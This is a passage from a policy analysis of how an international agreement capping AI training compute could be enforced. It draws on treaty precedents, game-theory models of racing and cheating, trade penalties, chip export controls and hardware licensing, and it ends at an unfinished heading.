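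Suspicions that inspectors are spying are sometimes justified. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, and officials partly confirmed it. The MIRI draft requires both states to accept the inspectors. This would reduce the risk of spying, but an accused state could also use the requirement to reject one inspector after another. The draft provides for lists of approved inspectors, which would help if the two sides agreed on the names before a dispute.

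Even when the evidence is good, rulings have been slow.

| Case | First evidence | Finding or admission | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellite images, 1983 | Soviet admission, 1989 | 6 years |
| Iran's secret nuclear sites | Exiles' disclosure, 2002 | IAEA board, 2005 | 3 years |
| Uranium traces in Iran | IAEA investigation from 2018 | IAEA board, 2025 | 7 years |
| Sarin at Khan Shaykhun | Attack in April 2017 | UN and OPCW team, October 2017 | 6 months |

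American models were roughly six to eight months ahead of Chinese ones in 2026. Only the Khan Shaykhun ruling came quickly enough to matter with a lead that short, and its investigators already had a mandate, a staff and a single question to answer. An AI agreement would need a similar team, kept in place permanently. The team could rule sooner still by starting with simple facts, such as whether a site held more chips than its owner had declared. Undeclared chips would already be a violation, even if working out what they had trained could take much longer.

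### One accusation in two countries

Suppose both countries have joined an agreement with MIRI's limits. Satellite images show a new building in western China with heavy cooling equipment and its own substation, and power data suggest that its computers use about 7 megawatts. Nobody has declared the building, which could contain 10,000 H100s or ordinary servers that the agreement does not cover. Then suppose China finds an identical building in Texas.

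If the host government knows about a banned cluster and wants to keep it secret, the most likely results are these:

| Design | Building in China | Building in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and Security Council | The board probably rules against China, which vetoes sanctions | The board may or may not rule against the United States, which vetoes sanctions |
| MIRI's Executive Council | China blocks the inspection | The United States blocks the inspection |
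| Two-state commission | Talks without a ruling | Talks without a ruling |

Only the agency could rule against the host government's wishes. Its staff would ask to visit a site, and the board could treat a refusal as non-compliance without knowing what was inside, as the IAEA's board did with North Korea in 1993. China would probably lose such a vote if the board resembled the IAEA's, where Western countries and their partners have recently been able to form a majority.

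The United States would have a better chance than China of winning a vote on an agency's board, because many members would depend on it for their defence or for AI chips. Its European allies' support would not be certain, though, since they voted to appoint the UN's scientific panel on AI in February 2026 when the United States voted against it. Beijing could reasonably expect less even treatment from an agency than from the other two designs, which would both give China and the United States the same power to obstruct.

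Under the MIRI draft, China or the United States could obstruct an investigation without technically breaking a rule. The accused government would reply on time that the suspected building was an ordinary data centre, then refuse an inspection. The accuser would still have no ruling a year later. It would have to drop the matter or act on its own intelligence, and other countries would have no independent finding to help them decide which side to believe.

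A joint commission would do no better at first, but neither side would have to take a public position. The accuser could show some of its evidence in private, and the host could offer a visit in return for one elsewhere. Such a bargain would work only if the host wanted something from the accuser, as the Soviet Union eventually did over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

The results would be different if the host government did not know about the chips. A Chinese province might have sheltered a favoured company, or an American company might have hidden a cluster from its own regulator. Beijing could send inspectors immediately, as it did to the factories making CFC-11, and would probably rather do so after a private warning than a public accusation. A commission would suit Beijing best. Washington would also have reason to cooperate, but if the company refused entry, officials might need a warrant before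 they could show foreign inspectors around, and the MIRI draft's 24-hour limit leaves little time to get one from a court.

In this case MIRI's Council could also work as intended, because the host government could vote for a finding against its own company without admitting that it had cheated. But the accuser might not be able to tell whether the government had been deceived or was sacrificing the company to protect itself.

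Snapback would remove the veto from the agency design, but it would make enforcement against China and against the United States less equal. If the United States triggered automatic sanctions on China, its allies would probably apply many of them, but few countries could afford to apply the same sanctions to the United States if China triggered them. Each government would also have to accept that its rival could start the process because of a building that held only ordinary servers.

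Changing the vote on inspections would help more. Under a rule like the OPCW's, the building in China or Texas would have to open to inspectors within 24 hours unless both governments wanted to cancel the visit. Inspectors could count 10,000 chips without reading any code, and both governments would learn the result whether or not the Council ruled on it. The host could still refuse to let them in, but that would be an open breach of the agreement, which other countries could recognise without deciding whose satellite analysts were right.

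## Reciprocity and withdrawal

If China kept its building closed, the United States could stop complying too, without a vote or a ruling. This is reciprocity, the easiest form of enforcement. China could also use it against the United States, since a government needs no power over its rival to do so, only the ability to resume what it had agreed to stop.

If one party seriously breaches a two-country treaty, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties entitles the other to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. China has joined the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

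Reciprocity deters a state from breaking an agreement only if the state would rather keep it than go back to open competition. Theorists disagree about whether states in a race to build superintelligence would have that preference.

### Two models of the race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as it is sure the other will also show restraint. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state. The figures for the trust dilemma come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), and changing one of them produces a prisoner's dilemma.

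| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| This state races, the other holds back | 12 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| This state holds back, the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the first case both states race and get 1 each, although they could have had 10. But if they face the same choice month after month, each may hold back because racing could lead the other to race in later months.

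In the second case, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. It races only out of fear that the rival will. Let q be its confidence that the rival will hold back. Restraint is the better choice if

10q > 2q + (1 − q)

which is true when q is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, q would have to exceed one half. The worse a race looks by comparison, the less certain each side needs to be about the other, and the less perfect the inspections have to be.

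### The argument of "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but ask what else would follow if both were true.

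If a state were building an AI system that could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have a strong reason to stop the project before it was finished, by force if necessary. The leading state could avoid an attack if its rival did not understand what was at stake, but then the rival would not be racing either. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but that would be hard with so many chips, buildings and staff. Or the rival might hold off because it still expected to win, but then it would have to be close behind, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

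Beating China would also be dangerous for the United States. An AI system could gain a decisive advantage over every army and every other AI only if its abilities improved extremely fast, which is when engineers would be least likely to keep control of it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and the United States could lose its democracy.

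Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China should both prefer mutual restraint, and that the danger of conflict "may be enforcement enough" once leaders understand it. But they also give an example in which the United States builds superintelligence anyway. It believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of the system. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. On the same figures, an agreement would change the American decision if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10 percent.

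The argument is convincing for a government that believes in both the prize and the danger. It also depends on inspectors being able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could, because such a project would need the very largest data centres. They accept that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. The distinction is already difficult under a limit as low as the MIRI draft's, because a developer could exceed that limit without a huge data centre.

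### What leaders believe

Many AI researchers take the danger seriously. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But there is much less evidence that the presidents who would negotiate a treaty agree with them.

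*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and finds that his administration has shown little concern about controlling superintelligence. Yet his government has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a government that expects the winner to dominate the world.

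Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, though they warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. Some Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

Neither government clearly accepts the assumptions behind "The Manhattan Trap". A government that doubts superintelligence is possible has less reason to race but also little reason to admit inspectors. The worst case is a leader who believes in the advantage superintelligence would bring but not in its danger. He would value racing alone at 12 rather than 2, so for him the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman could fairly call these beliefs inconsistent, but leaders often hold inconsistent beliefs.

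Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put a number on how much danger a government has to see. In their model two states each decide once whether to pause or race. Racing increases a state's speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it has built. Let C be the cost of losing control, where winning safely is worth 1. If the other side pauses, a state prefers to pause too when

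C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × k − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and r is the risk of losing control. σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and k is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

If the winner gets everything (W = 1), r = 0.15 and σ = 0.1, two evenly matched states will each race whatever the other does when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. If one state has an 80 percent chance of winning, the weaker state will join a pause only when C is above about 3.1, because it has more to gain from extra speed. China is behind, so on these assumptions it would have to fear losing control more than the United States does before it joined a pause.

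The model is crude, and its authors acknowledge that real governments make a series of choices and worry about elections. Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, suggest that the question is open. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines both kinds of dilemma in one model. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes catastrophic risks.

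### When cheating pays

Even a state that values an agreement may be tempted to cheat for as long as nobody notices. A simple model with invented figures illustrates when it would cheat.

Let B be the value to a state of continued mutual restraint over open racing, g its gain from each month of secret cheating, and p the chance each month that the other side catches it. Cheating then lasts 1/p months on average. When it ends, the other side stops complying too and the state loses B. Compliance pays if

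B > g / p

Suppose B = 12 and g = 2. If p = 0.10, cheating lasts ten months on average and brings in 20, which is more than 12, so the state cheats. If p = 0.25, it lasts four months and brings in 8, so the state complies. The state's choice changes at p = g/B, or about 17 percent a month. In practice, p would depend on the inspection methods and how well they work together.

The United States has far more chips than China, so it would probably pull ahead in a renewed AI race. The threat to resume racing is therefore stronger against China than against the United States, unless American leaders fear the race itself.

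The model also gives every month of cheating the same value. But six months of secret work might give the cheat a lead its rival could never close, worth another 30. At p = 0.25, the cheat has an 18 percent chance of lasting six months (0.75⁶), which adds about 5.3 to the original 8. Cheating would then be worth 13.3, compared with 12 for compliance. Faster detection would reduce the value of cheating, to about 4.5 at p = 0.5. But once a state has such a lead, its rival can no longer punish it by resuming the race.

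Suspicion can have the same effect as a decisive lead. If a state believes there is a chance s that the other side is already cheating, it can expect at most (1 − s) × B from its own compliance. At p = 0.25, compliance is no longer worthwhile once s exceeds one third. In the earlier example of an unexplained building, the chance of a violation was 27 percent after an alarm and 62 percent after the host refused an inspection. Two governments that were both complying could therefore abandon the agreement because each had refused inspections to protect military secrets.

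Ending the whole agreement is also a poor response to a small breach. Answering a refused inspection by refusing one in return lowers p for both sides and makes cheating more attractive. Matching the suspected gain would be safer. If a building that might hold 10,000 chips stays closed to inspectors, the other side could exempt 10,000 of its own chips from the limits until the building opens.

Yet any such response adds to the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. A government that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone may not want to answer one forbidden training run with another. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with C above 8.9 would never carry out a threat to race. A rival that knows this and fears superintelligence less can cheat without worrying about retaliation in kind. Reciprocity works best on governments that fear a race but fear losing one even more.

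### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie studied whether it might be better to make cheating physically impossible, in work for ARIA, a British government research agency. They propose fitting each AI chip with a tamper-resistant processor, similar to the device that Scher and Thiergart hoped for. In a verification-based agreement, the processors would only report what the chips had done. In a ruleset-based agreement, they would block forbidden work, such as a training run above a compute threshold. The chips' owner could not change the rules without digital signatures from all or most of the parties.

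The second kind sounds safer, but Aarne and Petrie think the first would probably be more stable. In their model, the value of keeping the agreement is 1, and a state has no reason to break it if

U × (1 − d) × w < 1

where U is the value of winning the race, d is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and w is the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win. With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, cheating pays only if w is above 74 percent. If winning is worth 2, it pays above 56 percent.

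The two kinds of agreement differ mainly in w. When the chips only report, a state that catches its rival can use all its own chips freely the same day, so cheating first brings little advantage. When the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly found a way around them faces a rival whose chips are still locked. A single software flaw might free a huge number of chips at once. The cheating state could also refuse to sign any change to the rules that would unlock its rival's chips.

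Enforcement by the chips has an important advantage over a verification-based agreement, which leaves both countries with large stocks of unrestricted chips and so could collapse into a very fast race. If a few hours of cheating could win a decisive advantage, chips that block prohibited work would be safer, but Aarne and Petrie consider such a quick win implausible at present.

Their figures depend, as they acknowledge, on a harsh assumption that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, cheating would be the better choice whenever w was above 61 percent, not 74. Under the model, a strong leader might also never join. With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a state that already had an 80 percent chance of winning would value the race at 1.08 and the agreement at 1. It would join if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17 percent, or if the country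 behind made concessions.

In simpler agreements without special chips, a party that destroyed or locked its spare hardware would show good faith but lose its means of retaliation.

### Leaving lawfully

A state that wants to race does not have to cheat if the treaty lets it leave. In a July 2026 survey of arms-control and environmental treaties, Finke found none with criteria for judging whether its purpose had been achieved. The treaties mostly deal with states that want to leave early. Several arms treaties let a party withdraw if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

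| Treaty | Duration | Notice required to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | 3 months |
| Treaty on missile defences, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | 6 months |
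| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with an extension of up to 5 | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years |

Finke lists six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but its text requires three.

Finke recommends an initial period of five years for a cap on training runs. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which the parties could safely raise the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could also leave early because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

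Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on how quickly a country can build a data centre. If a state outside the agreement obtained enough chips to reach the cap and started building a site for them, the parties would need time to respond before it caught up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. That would be a fairly short notice period, since about 72 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require at least that much notice. If no outside state could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

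Four months may be enough to respond to an outsider, but it gives less protection against a member that withdraws. The United States already has large data centres, so it could give notice, prepare its code and data, and start an enormous training run on the day its obligations ended. China could prepare during the same four months but would have fewer chips. The parties could reduce this advantage by keeping inspectors in place throughout the notice period and banning preparations for larger runs, although preparations are harder to detect than runs.

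A fixed end date creates a different problem. Finke points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse will spend its last years preparing for the race. In the earlier illustration, cheating could start well before then. If B = 12 represents five years of restraint and shrinks evenly over that period, it falls below 8 after 20 months. From then on, a state that expects no renewal does better by cheating, even if its rival has a 25 percent chance of catching it each month. The parties would therefore need to settle the extension early, while both still have a lot to lose.

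A state might still be able to leave a treaty that had no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a party can sometimes claim that the treaty implies a right to leave, or that an unforeseen change has transformed its obligations. Finke suggests that the second argument might apply if an outsider came close to building more advanced AI than the parties had. A great power determined to leave could make either argument, and nobody could force it to stay.

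### North Korea leaves the NPT

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, soon after the IAEA's board demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would withdraw. It suspended its withdrawal that June, one day before the three-month notice period ended, and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors.

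That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced its withdrawal again, citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution. It claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice, because it had served the rest in 1993. Finke notes that many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty.

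North Korea built up its nuclear programme while it was a member of the treaty, then left when inspections became inconvenient. The dispute over the legal status of its withdrawal has not restrained it. The Security Council discussed the withdrawal in April 2003 but took no action, and imposed nuclear sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

A member of an AI agreement could do something similar with chips, or with what it had learned about how inspectors work. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving the NPT, and encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment from a state that leaves. An AI agreement could go further and keep every chip a member bought under it subject to inspection after the member left. The rule would be difficult to enforce inside a country that had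 just expelled the inspectors, so suppliers would need some other way to control the chips.

### How New START ended

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. He did not use the treaty's withdrawal clause, and he promised to respect its limits.

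The United States reciprocated only in part. During 2023 it stopped sending Russia most of the data and notifications that the treaty required, and said it would resume if Russia returned to compliance. It kept its deployed weapons within the treaty's limits. Russia did not return to compliance, so the American response failed to restore inspections, though it did not start an arms race.

Each government could partly check whether the other was keeping to the limits, because satellites can photograph missile silos, submarines in port and bomber bases. Satellites cannot show what a chip is calculating, so if two countries stopped inspections but promised to respect a cap on training runs, they would have much less reason to believe each other.

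The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had already used their one extension, and Cyprus Mail's *As treaty expires, Russia says it’s still ready to talk to US* (2026) reports that they had no legal way to extend it again. Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump never formally responded. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin ruled out an informal extension, according to Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

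Washington's main objection was that the treaty left out China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, calling a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". China has an estimated 600 warheads, compared with about 4,000 each for the United States and Russia, and refuses to join talks on limits. Russia replied that Britain and France should then be included too. A two-country AI agreement could end the same way if a third country neared the cap and one party refused to renew unless that country joined.

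Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). As described in the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in November affirmed the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, but contained no new limits.

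Experts cited by Cyprus Mail think each side could deploy hundreds of extra warheads within a couple of years of the treaty's end. That leaves some time to negotiate a replacement. But if an AI agreement expired, a large developer could complete a previously banned training run within days, so the parties would need the next agreement in force before the old one ended.

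## Economic penalties, chip supply and rewards

Most governments have too few chips to threaten to start an AI race, and a government that fears a race may not want to start one. Both kinds of government can still refuse to trade with a state that breaks the rule or has not agreed to it. They don't need a world authority to do this, because every government already decides what may cross its own border.

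### Three ways to use market access

From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol could no longer import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also agreed to stop buying refrigerators, car air conditioners and similar products containing CFCs from non-members. A non-member could avoid the ban by proving that it kept to the treaty's limits. South Korea, which exported cars and appliances, joined in 1992, partly to protect those exports.

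China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, after the members had added a reward to the penalty of a trade ban. In 1990 they set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, and promised to increase it from 160 million dollars to 240 million if China and India joined. By 2009 every country in the United Nations was a member. The trade ban applied only to non-members, so it could not prevent the later CFC-11 emissions from Chinese factories. When China joined, it had less than 2 percent of the world economy, compared with about 17 percent now, and could not easily have done without foreign buyers.

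The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members that sets standards for fighting money laundering, is not based on a treaty. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls and a "black list" of those with the weakest, which in 2025 were Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. Banks elsewhere then check customers from those countries more closely, or drop them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

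FATF has never listed China or the United States. Its examiners found serious gaps in how the United States (in 2016) and China (in 2019) recorded who owned companies, though neither did badly enough overall to qualify for a list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had still not listed it by late 2025, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. FATF decides by consensus, so China, a member since 2007, could block its own listing. Even if China were listed, few international banks could afford to drop their Chinese customers.

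In a 2015 paper on "climate clubs", the American economist William Nordhaus modelled how large a trade penalty has to be to get countries to join. In his model, club members charge a minimum price for carbon emissions at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Each of 15 world regions joins if the tariff would cost it more than cutting its emissions. Without a tariff, the only stable club did almost nothing. At a carbon price of 25 dollars a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At 100 dollars, even a 10 percent tariff could not hold a large club together, because membership was too expensive.

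Nordhaus assumed that non-members would not retaliate, which is unrealistic for China. His tariffs would also be a weak threat in this case. If exporters absorb the whole tariff, staying outside costs a country roughly

X × m × t

where X is its exports as a share of GDP, m is the share of them that goes to club members and t is the tariff. China's exports are worth about 19 percent of its GDP. If half of them went to the club and the tariff were 5 percent, China would lose about 0.5 percent of GDP, or some 90 billion dollars a year. A government that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage would gladly pay that.

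Much higher tariffs from a single country have not isolated China either. The United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods sharply in 2025, briefly to 145 percent. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026) cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that American imports from China fell by about $130 billion that year, and that other suppliers replaced roughly two-thirds of the lost imports. China sold more to other countries, and its total exports grew.

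### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues applied these ideas to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions rather than companies, checking whether each government enforced the standards on its own developers. Members would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions. A country might have to apply these bans itself to stay certified, which would make it harder to trade freely with both certified and uncertified jurisdictions.

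Aviation already works partly this way. In May 2021 American regulators decided that Mexico's aviation authority no longer met international standards. Until the authority met them again in September 2023, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States, however safe their own aircraft were.

A scheme like this could apply to China from the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with oversight thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and lists the threshold suggested by Trager and colleagues as 10²⁴. Leading Chinese developers already train above 10²⁴ FLOP.

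The import ban would be hard to apply. A laboratory can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but no test of a car will show whether its engineers used an uncertified model to design it. Members could limit the ban to AI services and products that contain a model, but that would block only a small part of China's exports. If they banned everything made using AI, they would soon be refusing most Chinese manufactured goods, at great cost to themselves. Neither version would keep out open-weight models.

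China could also respond with its own certificate, issued by WAICO to its members, which would leave third countries to choose between two markets. An audit of a government's laws also reveals little about a secret project that government runs. Certification suits countries that are willing to comply but regulate badly, which probably describes most countries.

The United States has begun to exclude Chinese AI unilaterally. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and asked Washington to use the new AI dialogue instead. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a ban that followed published standards and also applied to American companies.

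### Chips as leverage

AI chips make a better target than trade in general, because China needs them and only a few companies can supply the best ones. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines, so Chinese factories make their best chips with older machines, which takes more steps and wastes more chips. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, has restricted both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them.

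Washington relaxed the first restriction in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia may send China at most half as many chips as it sells to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States must test them, and eligible chips that pass through the country incur a 25 percent tariff. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips stayed off limits, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

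Licensing data released by a US House committee show that the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, as Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reports. Most apparently never arrived. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips, without explaining why.

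The number of chips available matters less for rules that set a low limit on training compute. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 24 days, but one company's 10,000 chips could already reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Even if sales stopped and a tenth of the existing chips failed each year, about 80 percent would still work after two years. An embargo therefore limits a country's future models much more than the training run that provoked it.

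### The November 2026 rule

Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. On 16 November BIS issued a rule against this. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it gives companies with headquarters or parent companies in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), where

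TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs up to about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 TPP. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

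This threshold is low for export controls but high for a treaty like MIRI's. A company that rented 760 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about five and a half weeks.

The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. About 40 countries already faced such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

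Two features of the rule would be useful in a treaty. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the restriction follows a chip after its sale, so a data centre needs permission if it later starts to serve Chinese customers on a large scale. Exporters must also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. Separately, the Commerce Department has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. This is close to what Trager and colleagues recommend, except that the US alone would set the standard and judge who had met it.

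### Smuggling and China's own chips

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate would be enough for 140 clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to exceed the MIRI limit in a month.

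The largest recent case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Reuters found that the company had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts for China, including dealings with an Alibaba subsidiary, according to *Nvidia CFO says 'everything is intact' as CEO Huang denies sharing secrets* (2026). American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that to his knowledge it had sent no chips to China. The contracts do not prove that it did, because a company in Singapore could lawfully rent such chips to Chinese customers at the time.

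The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* reports that researchers found numerical patterns in the parameters of leading Chinese open-weight models which suggest that the developers trained them on Blackwell chips. If the method is reliable, it could help detect banned hardware, but it can't show whether the chips were in China or in a rented building in Malaysia.

China's own output is still small. Chris McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the 910C, in 2026. Since a 910C is about 80 percent as fast as an H100, those chips would supply less computing power than the H200s waiting in Hong Kong could. These figures are a forecast and a plan, not counts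 of finished chips. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had a policy to defend, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times.

This leverage will not last forever. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine that only ASML sells. The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for 2028. An agreement that relied on withholding chips from China would need another penalty ready by the time Chinese factories caught up.

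### Licences that expire

An embargo would work faster if it could also disable the chips a country already had. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include "offline licensing" among the tools for a global pause on large training runs. They compare such tools to payroll tax, which the state takes before the employee receives the money.

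Under offline licensing, the manufacturer gives each chip an identity number and a public key, which lets the chip check a digital signature but not forge one. The licensing authority signs a short message containing the chip's number, a serial number and an allowance of operations. The chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance as it works, and stops at zero. The owner can load the licence from a memory stick, so the chip needs no internet connection and reveals nothing about its work.

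The authority would punish a violator by no longer issuing it licences, but the penalty would take effect only as the old ones ran out. An H100 performs about 10²¹ FLOP a month, so 10,000 of them with new monthly licences could still perform 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI limit, before the licences expired. Licences would have to last no more than three days to keep that many chips within the limit. But the same chips might be serving hospitals and banks, and with licences that short, a technical fault or an unrelated political dispute could shut them down within days. Inspections would still be needed, because counting a chip's operations doesn't show whether it is training a model or answering questions.

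Whoever held the signing key would have power over everyone's chips, so governments might prefer to share it. Suppose three parties want any two of them to be able to issue a licence. They can hide the secret key s in a straight line

f(x) = s + ax

where a is a random number. The first party gets f(1), the second f(2) and the third f(3). Any two of these values determine the line, and so reveal s = f(0). With the kind of arithmetic that cryptographers use, one value alone reveals nothing. Related methods let two parties sign a licence without ever assembling the whole key.

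The number of signatures required decides who can stop the chips.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Who could stop the chips by refusing |
|---|---|
| Both the United States and China | Either country |
| Either the United States or China | Only the two together |
| Any two of the United States, China and a third party | Any two of the three |

The first system gives China and the United States equal power, though the United States has far more chips to lose. The second would let a violator license its own chips. The third lets the outsider decide whenever the two countries disagree, and neither has shown any wish for that. Each system would have to cover the chips China makes itself, and both governments would have to replace or modify the millions of existing chips that lack such a lock.

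### Nvidia's summons in Beijing

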